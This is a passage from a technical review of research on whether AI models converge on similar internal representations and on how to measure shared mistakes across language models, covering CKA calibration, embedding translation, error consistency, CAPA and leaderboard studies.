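⟨f(x_a), f(x_b)⟩ = log [ P(x_a, x_b) / (P(x_a) P(x_b)) ] + constant,

where P(x_a, x_b) is the probability that the two observations occur together. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text, these probabilities are the same for images and texts, and so are the inner products. The two models then agree on every similarity.

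Real images and texts do not correspond one to one. Captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture clearly expresses a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech." Huh and colleagues expect the missing information to limit the resemblance, and found that more detailed captions increased it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers do not agree on what the shared representation would be. It also argues that the models and their capacity are unlikely to fully explain the resemblance, because a representation also depends on the inputs.

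### How model size inflates the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that much of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Larger models tend to be wider, with longer vectors, and deeper, with more layers. Both properties can raise a similarity score even if two models have nothing in common.

Width matters because random vectors are never perfectly unrelated in a finite sample. If two models produce independent random vectors with d_A and d_B numbers, and a researcher compares them on n inputs, the expected squared size of the table of covariances between them is

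d_A d_B / (n − 1).

The chance level of CKA grows with the ratio of vector length to the number of inputs. In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated from Huh and colleagues, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8. At a ratio of 8, pure noise would give a CKA of about 0.9. Trained models spread their information over fewer effective dimensions, so their chance level is lower but still not zero. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) regardless of vector length.

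Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 noisy scores will be well above the average. Deeper models have more pairs and so more chances of a high score.

Permutation calibration corrects for both effects by measuring how high the score would be if the models' inputs did not correspond:

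1. Compute the score on the correctly matched inputs. If the result is the maximum over all pairs of layers, use that maximum.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image goes with a random caption. Apply the same shuffle to all its layers and compute the score again, including the maximum.
3. Repeat this many times, and set a threshold τ at roughly the 95th percentile of all the scores.
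4. Convert the original score s into a calibrated score, max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

Calibration can give a larger model a lower score than a smaller one even when its raw score is higher. For example, if the smaller model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, its calibrated score is 0.20. If the larger model scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65, its calibrated score is 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Other global measures, which take all pairs of inputs into account, also lost most of their trend, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs showed no alignment after calibration, so the models matched on which inputs were neighbours but not on the distances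 between them.

Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs they represent as neighbours. They call it a refinement of the Platonic version, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. The language models they tested came from three older families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, so the result is not direct evidence about the frontier models of 2026.

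### Disputes over scale, distance and calibration

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that 1,024 images are too few for most of them to have a close match. A car's nearest neighbour may just be another vehicle, and two models can agree on it because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of images, a vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

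Koepke and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of candidate neighbours to 15 million. With k = 10, overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap between two vision models or two language models was much more stable, with values between 0.35 and 0.62. When k grew in proportion to the collection, overlap between vision and language models was also stable. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

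The trend did not continue for the strongest models in a set of 55 that included newer language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, similarity to the vision model levelled off among models stronger than the best one in the original study.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) disputed the contrast between local and global agreement. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, the paper used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. With n inputs the tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

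They then made both neighbour overlap and tree overlap sensitive to distance, by giving each shared link between inputs i and j the weight

exp( −|log D_A(i,j) − log D_B(i,j)| / τ ).

Here D_A and D_B are the rescaled distances in the two models, and τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the calibration threshold. A small τ penalizes mismatches in distance heavily. Without the distance requirement, similarity generally rose with model capacity for both neighbours and trees, even after calibration. As the requirement became stricter, similarity fell and the trend flattened for both. You et al. conclude that, at both scales, models converge on which items are related but much less on how far apart those items are.

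Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October with *From Plato to Aristotle*, which shows that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88 percent of those the two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The other shared links were more numerous than expected by chance, but had no established trend with model size. Spanning trees therefore provide little independent evidence of convergence at the global scale.

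Shi and colleagues suggest that the rival hypotheses conflict largely because they rest on tests of different strength. If two models agree on all distances between inputs, they also agree on the order of those distances and therefore on every input's neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. They arrange such tests in a lattice, a mathematical structure in which some tests rank as stronger than others and some pairs are unranked. Their Lattice Representation Hypothesis describes what two models share by the set of tests they pass.

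They also question the calibration. For one pair of layers, the average CKA after shuffling is

√(r_A r_B) / (n − 1),

where r_A and r_B are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two layers use. Layers differ a lot in this number. When a researcher calibrates the maximum over all layers, the threshold ends up close to the highest chance level of any pair, which may not be the pair with the best real match. If a larger model has even one layer with many effective dimensions, the threshold can rise faster than the score, and the trend then shrinks or reverses even if the best match improved.

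The table compares each of four families of language models with 17 vision models. The trend is the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA score.

| Language model family | Sizes (parameters) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
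| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and found that the trend had the same sign before and after calibration in all four families. Gröger and colleagues' result therefore does not show that there is no global convergence.

The reply does not show that global convergence is present, either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each in this analysis, too few for a statistically significant trend. Even the finding that survived calibration can depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the vectors to equal length, the BLOOMZ trend at middle depth went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. It is still unclear whether vision and language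 models are converging globally.

Shi and colleagues also attribute at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found to a change of scale, because a fixed k in a larger collection covers only very close neighbours. Koepke and colleagues would largely agree, since they argue that the models differ at that finer scale. Shi and colleagues' own measurements fit this reading. As the number of images grew from 256 to 16,384, overlap fell steeply between vision and language models, but hardly at all between language models that differed only in their random seed.

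### Whether similar structure means similar content

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure does not establish what the models represent. It draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. For example, an internal state might occur whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, so that the horse triggers an error, or it might equally represent "dog, or horse in poor light", with no error. The correlation between the state and its causes cannot settle which interpretation is right.

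Shared mistakes, as well as shared knowledge, can give two models a high score on both neighbour overlap and CKA. If both models place a badly lit horse among the same dogs, for example, their neighbours match as closely as if both had recognised the horse.

Landau and Keren favour theories that tie a state's content to its function, including how the rest of the system uses it. On these theories, researchers would have to trace how a state affects the model's later computations and its success at a task. Without that, they argue, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis can also be read modestly, as a claim about a shared statistical model of the data. The objection mainly affects the stronger reading, that models are recovering the structure of reality itself, but not the measured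 similarities.

### Translating embeddings between models

If two models arrange texts in nearly the same way, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into the other's. This is easy when both models have encoded the same texts. Jha and colleagues built a system, vec2vec, that learns to translate even when the vectors from the two models come from different texts.

An adapter for each model converts its vectors into a common form, and a second adapter converts them back or into the other model's form. During training, another network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors that this network misclassifies as real. The translator must also recover the original vector after translating it into the other model's form and back, and preserve the relations between texts.

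To test the result, Jha and colleagues translated a text's vector and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real vectors in the target model belonged to the same text. From GTE to GTR, it did 91 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for untranslated vectors. Success rates for other pairs ranged from 82 to 100 percent. Some pairs hardly needed translation. The raw vectors of GTE and Stella, both built on BERT, matched perfectly, probably because the two models inherited similar coordinates from the same starting network. Shared lineage can produce a much closer resemblance than convergence does.

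The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia text. They still did well on most tweets, but their success rate on medical records fell to 1 percent for some model pairs. Translation to and from CLIP, which was also trained on images, succeeded between 0 and 72 percent of the time. Training was unstable, so the team ran it several times and kept the best result.

Jha and colleagues take their findings as strong evidence for a version of the Platonic hypothesis for text. The drop on medical records suggests a narrower conclusion, that the models arrange familiar kinds of text alike. The embedding models came from several developers, but apart from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model used in one test, they had only 109 to 278 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They are also designed to produce vectors for search, not to answer questions.

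### Language models from different developers

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on general-purpose language models. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For every layer, they recorded the vector of each text's last token and used these vectors to find the text's ten nearest neighbours.

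For one of the texts, an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would share a single neighbour in only about one of 20 such comparisons. The seven shared texts had no obvious topic in common, though many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

Both models may have picked up on this superficial feature, but that cannot be the whole explanation. In layer 30 of the Llama model, the same article had ten completely different neighbours, six of which were also its neighbours in layer 40 of Gemma. The arrangement of articles changed in a similar way across the layers of both models.

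Wolfram and Schein found that in every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths were more alike than other layers. This pattern was statistically significant even after allowing for the dependence between adjacent layers. When a large model was paired with a much smaller one, several middle layers of the large model corresponded to a few in the small one. The statistical test supports the pattern across layers, but it does not show that any two models are nearly identical.

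Koepke and colleagues also compared language models with each other, as a benchmark for their comparisons with vision models. They gave six models from different families long descriptions of images and ranked the distances between images of the same kind of object, such as two pictures of the same breed of dog. The rank correlation between models was 0.94 to 0.98, much closer agreement than between language and vision models. With the original short Wikipedia captions, a comparable correlation over all the images was 0.75 for one pair of models from different families. Short text seems to allow larger differences between models.

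These results make it likely that open-weight language models from different developers organise ordinary text in similar ways, but they do not cover closed models such as Claude and Gemini. Similarity also depends on the input. Wolfram and Schein compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and found that their vectors were similar at every depth on web text, but much less similar in the later layers on instructions. Comparisons on web text can therefore miss differences that appear when people use the models as assistants.

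## How overlap in mistakes is measured

For closed models, outsiders can compare only the answers. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. If their errors are independent, two models with 90 percent accuracy will both be right on 81 percent of questions, and two with 50 percent accuracy on only 25 percent. Researchers have several ways to separate this kind of agreement from a tendency to fail together, and these methods can give very different scores for the same answers.

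Suppose that models A and B each answer 100 questions with four options, and each gets 80 right.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 75 | 5 |
| A wrong | 5 | 15 (same wrong option on 9, different ones on 6) |

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which both models choose the same option:

raw agreement = (75 + 9) / 100 = 0.84.

The raw agreement rate, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, is not adjusted for accuracy. Two independent models that were each right 80 percent of the time and otherwise guessed at random among the wrong options would have an agreement rate of about 0.65, almost entirely because both would be right on 64 percent of questions.

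### Agreement when both models are wrong

The error agreement rate leaves out every question that either model got right:

error agreement rate = (same wrong answer) / (both wrong) = 9 / 15 = 0.60.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They count only these cases because accurate models share many right answers, so overall agreement would not isolate shared errors. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree 1/3 of the time.

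The error agreement rate does not depend on how often the models fail together. If A and B were both wrong on only four questions, as independence predicts, but chose the same wrong option each time, the rate would be 1.0. Yet B would be right on 16 of the 20 questions that A missed, which would make B a useful check on A.

The questions that both models get wrong also differ from pair to pair. For two strong models, these questions are few and mostly unusually hard or faulty, so a difference in overlap between two pairs may come from the questions rather than the models.

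Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, combine the two kinds of overlap. They start from the questions that at least one model got wrong and calculate the share on which both gave the same wrong answer. This is the joint failure rate multiplied by the error agreement rate:

15/25 × 9/15 = 9/25 = 0.36.

For independent models that guess at random among the wrong options, the result would be 4/36 × 1/3, or about 0.04.

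### Error consistency and phi

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a way to compare image classifiers with each other and with people. It uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. If p_A and p_B are the two accuracies, independent models would both be right or both be wrong on a share of questions equal to

e = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B).

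If o is the share actually observed, then

error consistency = (o − e) / (1 − e).

In the example, o = 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90 and e = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so error consistency is 0.22/0.32, or 0.69. A score of 0 means the models overlap as much as independent ones would, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. The formula is the same as Cohen's kappa, a long-established measure of agreement between two human raters.

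*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets the score as a rate of copying. When two models are equally accurate, the score is the share of questions on which one would have to copy the other's right-or-wrong result, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap. For A and B, that share is 69 percent.

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two lists with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. If w is the share of questions that both models got wrong,

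phi = [w − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)] / √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)].

In the example this is (0.15 − 0.04)/0.16, again 0.69. Phi and error consistency are always equal when the two models have the same accuracy, because both then measure the excess overlap as a fraction of the same maximum.

Error consistency and phi differ when one model is more accurate than the other. Suppose A gets 90 of 100 questions right, B gets 70 right, and B misses everything that A misses. Their errors overlap as much as these accuracies permit, yet error consistency is only 0.41 and phi is 0.51. A low score may therefore reflect only a difference in accuracy, so Klein and colleagues recommend comparing models of similar accuracy. They also note that error consistency is always 0 if exactly one of the models is perfect, and undefined if both are.

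Geirhos and colleagues rejected correlation because they considered it unsuitable for measuring agreement. But for language models, phi and error consistency share a larger weakness, because neither depends on which wrong answer is chosen. A and B would score 0.69 whether they picked the same wrong option on all 15 of their shared misses or on none.

A high score also does not prove that two models work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. In their example, the sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort always produce the same output by different methods.

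### CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. CAPA keeps the form of error consistency but treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It can also use the probability that each model gives to every option, because the chosen option alone can be misleading. For example, a model that splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options is much closer to one that splits it 49 to 51 than to one that splits it 99 to 1, even though only the 99 to 1 model chooses the same option.

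For n questions, the observed agreement is

o = (1/n) Σ_x Σ_i p_A(i | x) p_B(i | x),

where p_A(i | x) is the probability that A gives to option i of question x. This is how often the models would agree if each picked its answers at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

e = a_A a_B + (1 − a_A)(1 − a_B) · (average of 1/(m_x − 1)),

where a_A and a_B are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and m_x is the number of options in question x. The last factor assumes that independent models spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is then (o − e)/(1 − e), as before.

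Many closed models are offered without access to their probabilities. Researchers can then use hard choices, giving the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. In the example, this makes o the raw agreement of 0.84 and e = 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so CAPA is 0.187/0.347, or 0.54. This is lower than the error consistency of 0.69, mainly because the six questions with different wrong answers now count as disagreements.

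The table shows how the scores change when only the overlap in errors changes. Both models are 80 percent accurate in every row, and CAPA is calculated from the answers they select rather than the probabilities they assign.

| Case | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Raw agreement | Error agreement rate | Error consistency and phi | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 15 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
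| Many shared misses, always the same wrong option | 15 | 15 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Many shared misses, never the same wrong option | 15 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Few shared misses, always the same wrong option | 4 | 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Independent models | 4 | 1.3 on average | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CAPA is the only score in the table that reflects both kinds of overlap and adjusts for accuracy. Because it combines both kinds in one number, a CAPA of 0.54 doesn't show how often the models fail on the same question or how often they give the same wrong answer when they do.

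When computed from probabilities, CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose A and B choose the same options as before, but always give 85 percent probability to the chosen option and 5 percent to each of the others. CAPA falls from 0.54 to 0.24. A model with these probabilities would score only 0.45 against an exact copy of itself. CAPA can therefore rise from one generation of models to the next just because the newer ones are more confident.

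### When one wrong option is tempting

Both CAPA and the usual baseline for the error agreement rate assume that independent models choose evenly among the wrong options. People who write exams try to make wrong options (known as distractors) plausible, and one is often more tempting than the rest. If independent models choose the wrong options with probabilities q_1, q_2 and q_3, two that are both wrong will agree with probability

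q_1² + q_2² + q_3².

When two models both answer a question wrong, the probability that they pick the same wrong option by chance is 1/3 if the three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one option accounts for three quarters of the errors and the other two split the rest equally, the probability is 0.59, nearly all of the 0.60 in the example.

Wrong answers can also look more concentrated than they are, because some wrong option will be the most popular even if every model guesses at random. *FinExam-10K* (2026) calculates this effect for 188 questions from professional finance exams that all 17 models in the study got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the wrong options, the most popular one would have received about 60 percent of the answers on average where there were two wrong options, and about 45 percent where there were three.

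*ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in several languages, reports that the most popular wrong option received 65 percent of wrong answers in Arabic and 53 percent in Amharic. It compares both with a baseline of 33 percent, which is too low even if the models guess at random. If only two models are wrong and each guesses among three wrong options, the most popular one receives 67 percent on average. The expected share falls as more models err but stays above 33 percent, so the Amharic result may be little higher than chance would produce.

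Models' errors sometimes resemble random guesses among the wrong options. On two visual tasks in *Mind's Eye* (2026), the models' wrong answers were spread roughly evenly across those options.

Tieman and Markou replace the assumption with data. For each pair of models, they use the other models' wrong answers to estimate how often the two would give the same wrong answer to each question if their errors were independent. This baseline is more realistic, but it can also remove part of what a researcher wants to measure. If every model chooses the same wrong option because all of them learned the same misconception from the web, the baseline will include that misconception. The pair will then look independent, even though someone who uses one model to check the other will get the same wrong answer from both.

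All these baselines also treat questions as equally hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that allowing for difficulty can remove much of the apparent excess agreement.

### Question format and sample size

With two options there is only one wrong answer, so the error agreement rate is always 1 and CAPA with hard choices equals error consistency. With ten options, random guessing would produce fewer than two matches on 15 shared misses, so nine matches would be much more surprising than with four options. The error agreement rate would still be 0.60, however, and CAPA would rise only from 0.54 to 0.55. For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues set the probability that two models give the same wrong answer by chance to zero, which would raise CAPA to 0.56.

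The choice of adjustment for chance can change which models look more alike. On HELM, a public leaderboard where questions have four options, Kim and colleagues found an average error agreement rate of 0.60, compared with a chance level of 0.33. On a public Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 0.42 and the chance level 0.127. Dividing the rate by chance gives 1.8 for HELM and 3.3 for Hugging Face, so the Hugging Face models seem more alike. Subtracting chance and dividing by the maximum possible excess over chance, as error consistency does, gives 0.40 for HELM and 0.34 for Hugging Face, so the HELM models seem more alike.

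These measures are noisy when the sample of questions is small. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that even with 400 questions, a 95 percent confidence interval for error consistency spans about 0.2, and they expect the same considerations to apply to CAPA. The error agreement rate uses only the questions that both models miss, so it needs a larger sample. In the example, both models miss 15 questions, and the interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.80.

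### From pairs to larger groups

Pairwise scores do not determine how errors overlap in a larger group. Suppose a third model, C, is also 80 percent accurate and is wrong on 15 of the questions A gets wrong and 15 of those B gets wrong. All three models might be wrong on the same 15 questions. Or all three might be wrong on only ten, with each pair sharing another five errors on questions the third model gets right. Error consistency is 0.69 for every pair in both cases, but at least two of the three models are wrong on 15 questions in the first case and 25 in the second, which matters a lot to anyone relying on a majority vote.

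Goel and colleagues extend CAPA to larger groups by averaging over pairs, so the extended version can't distinguish these cases either. Tieman and Markou measure groups directly by calculating how often all five models in a group give the same answer when all five are wrong. Like this measure, the co-failure rate, which is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong, can't be calculated from pairwise scores.

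Models can often choose the same wrong answer even when they rarely all miss the same question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models. They report that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, but only five questions were missed by all 15 models.

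## Shared wrong answers across developers

When two language models from different developers both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens on two public leaderboards and in a hiring task. The leaderboards publish each model's answer to every question, so the team could compare hundreds of models without running them.

### Two leaderboards and a hiring task

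The Hugging Face leaderboard covers open-weight models, many of them fine-tuned versions of a few popular base models. Kim and colleagues started with the 500 most accurate entries. They kept the models from major developers that had usable data, and at most five from any individual. The resulting dataset had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. HELM, which Stanford University runs, also includes closed models. The HELM dataset had 71 models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 14,042 four-option questions.

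The average error agreement rate was 0.42 on Hugging Face and 0.60 on HELM, well above the 0.13 and 0.33 expected by chance. The rate exceeded chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM. Some of this excess probably comes from wrong options that almost any test-taker would find plausible, so the differences between pairs are more informative than the average.

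In the hiring task, 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings have no official right answer, so the team rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs by hand and defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65.

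This figure is hard to interpret because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating. Suppose the human rater scores a good candidate three points too low. Two models that rate the candidate correctly will both appear to score three points too high, so their measured errors will match even though neither model made a mistake. The leaderboards have less of this problem, although a wrong answer key can have a similar effect.

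### What predicts more overlap

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find out which pairs overlap most. It estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to the error agreement rate when the other features stay the same. For the Hugging Face models, the main terms are

error agreement rate = 0.398 + 0.066 (if same company) + 0.076 (if same architecture) + 0.014 a_1 + 0.013 a_2 + 0.023 a_1 a_2,

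where a_1 and a_2 are the two models' accuracies, in standard deviations above or below the average. The last term raises the prediction if both models are better than average or both are worse, and lowers it if one is better and the other worse.

The table adds up the terms for some typical pairs. For the résumés, the numbers are changes in the correlation between errors, and a model counts as accurate if its ratings closely follow the human ratings.

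| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (different companies, average accuracy) | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not known | not known |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |
| One more accurate, the other less | −0.023 | −0.026 | −0.043 |
| Both one standard deviation less accurate | −0.004 | −0.083 | −0.001 |

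On HELM, high accuracy predicts much more overlap than a shared developer does. On Hugging Face, a shared developer or architecture predicts a larger increase in overlap than a one-standard-deviation rise in accuracy does, and models of similar size also overlap more. In the résumé task, the effect of a shared developer is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Together, the features account for 34 percent of the variation in overlap between pairs of models on Hugging Face, 61 percent on HELM and 42 percent in the résumé task.

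The effect of architecture includes the effects of shared pretraining data and nearly identical weights, because fine-tuned versions of one base model have all three in common. The estimates are also less certain than their small standard errors suggest. The 349 Hugging Face models form 60,726 pairs, but these pairs are far from independent because each model appears in 348 of them.

The effect of accuracy on overlap depends partly on which questions the analysis includes. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on all questions that at least one model missed, not just those that both missed. On HELM, more accurate pairs still overlapped clearly more than less accurate ones. On Hugging Face, pairs of models one standard deviation above average accuracy and pairs one standard deviation below it both overlapped about 0.02 more than an average pair. Weak models miss more of the same questions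 by chance, so strong pairs with the same overlap must have more overlap beyond chance. But the pattern is less clear than in the main analysis.

### Two models that are almost the same

On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. They both missed roughly 3,100 questions, about 22 percent of the total, and chose different wrong answers on only about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models. For comparison, the rate was 97 percent for a Llama model that can read images and the text-only Llama model on which Meta probably based it.

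Two separately trained models are very unlikely to match this closely. One may derive from the other, both may run on the same underlying model, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers twice. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right. The regression treats the two as models from different companies, as it would any other pair whose developers have not disclosed a link. Some of the overlap between rival companies' models may therefore come from a common origin rather than from separate training runs that produced the same mistakes.

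### Similarity and capability

Goel and colleagues also found that stronger models make more similar mistakes. They measured similarity with CAPA, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance given two models' accuracies. Their 130 models, all official releases from established developers, came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Both studies used the leaderboard's version of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with 14 subjects, so they do not independently confirm each other. Goel and colleagues also used multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems.

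Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five equal groups by accuracy, then averaged each model's CAPA scores with models from other developers in the same group. This excluded similarities between models from the same developer and avoided pairing strong models with weak ones. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests, including in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most BIG-Bench Hard tasks. They call the correlation strong but do not give a number in the text.

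The rise in CAPA is unlikely to be due only to models becoming more confident, though that alone can raise the score. CAPA also rose when Goel and colleagues calculated it from the models' chosen options instead of their probabilities, and error consistency rose too. Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the models' probabilities without adjusting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

The team examined three possible explanations, including instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. But it also appeared among base models, so instruction tuning is at most part of the cause.

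Goel and colleagues also considered whether question difficulty explained why stronger models were more alike. Average CAPA was about the same on easy and hard questions, with a slight increase on the hardest, so they concluded that difficulty was not an important cause. However, they averaged over models of all strengths, so the result does not show whether strong models would still be more alike than weak ones on equally difficult questions.

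Goel and colleagues examined architecture last. They compared two versions of the Technology Innovation Institute's 7-billion-parameter Falcon3 model, a transformer and a Mamba network, with Llama and Mistral models of similar accuracy. The Mamba network processes text without attention.

| Compared with | Falcon3 transformer | Falcon3 Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.02 | 0.01 |
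| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that a different architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse. Their results could also mean that architecture does help, since in every row the Mamba version was less than half as similar to the other company's model as the transformer was. But with only one such pair of models, we can't separate the effect of architecture from other differences in training. All the similarity scores are also low, given a maximum of 1.

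### Similar writing and similar mistakes

The models in both studies date mostly from 2024 or earlier. Tieman and Markou studied a more recent set of 38 models from 20 providers, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.6. They asked whether models that write alike are more likely to make the same mistakes.

Their measure relies on file compression. A compressor saves space by exploiting patterns that repeat, so two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the normalised compression distance is

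NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

For example, if two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, their distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. Tieman and Markou calculated these distances for repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts.

The distance also depends on the answers' length and which characters they contain. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou scrambled each answer 20 times, which kept its length and characters but removed any meaningful order, and measured the distances between the scrambled versions. They then used a regression to remove the part of the original distance that the scrambled distances predict. The remainder, which they call "inferred generative-process diversity", reflects how the models order and structure their text.

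The correction can change how similar two models appear. The raw distance between IBM's Granite and Nous Research's Hermes (0.675) was almost the same as that between GPT-5.6 and xAI's Grok (0.678). After the correction, Granite and Hermes were closer than their characters predicted (−0.047), while GPT-5.6 and Grok were further apart than predicted (+0.013).

All 38 models then answered questions from ten benchmarks five times each. The benchmarks included tests of mathematics, graduate-level science and common misconceptions. Pairs of models whose writing differed more gave the same wrong answer less often, even after Tieman and Markou controlled for the models' accuracy and for how similar their open-ended answers were in meaning. The average partial rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.309 to −0.122.

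The correlation is weak but fairly consistent. It accounts for only about 5 percent of the remaining variation in rank, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. It weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better measures of similarity in meaning, and also weakened with two less sophisticated compressors. The result depended on the correction for scrambled text, without which pairs with a larger distance shared slightly more wrong answers.

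The measure had a modest practical use. Tieman and Markou considered all 501,942 possible groups of five models and selected the 200 most diverse for each benchmark. These groups, answering by majority vote, gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6.

The term "generative process" suggests more than the method can establish, because the text alone does not show how a model produced it. As Tieman and Markou acknowledge, the measure could pick up effects of the weights, post-training or settings. A common origin, or training on each other's outputs, might also lead models to write alike and make the same mistakes. The correlation helps predict which models share more wrong answers, but it does not show how much models' wrong answers overlap on average.

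### Confident errors on graduate-level science

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Each model answered every question many times, and Ding used the model's most common answer to each question.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Error agreement rate | Expected by chance | p-value |
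|---|---|---|---|---|---|
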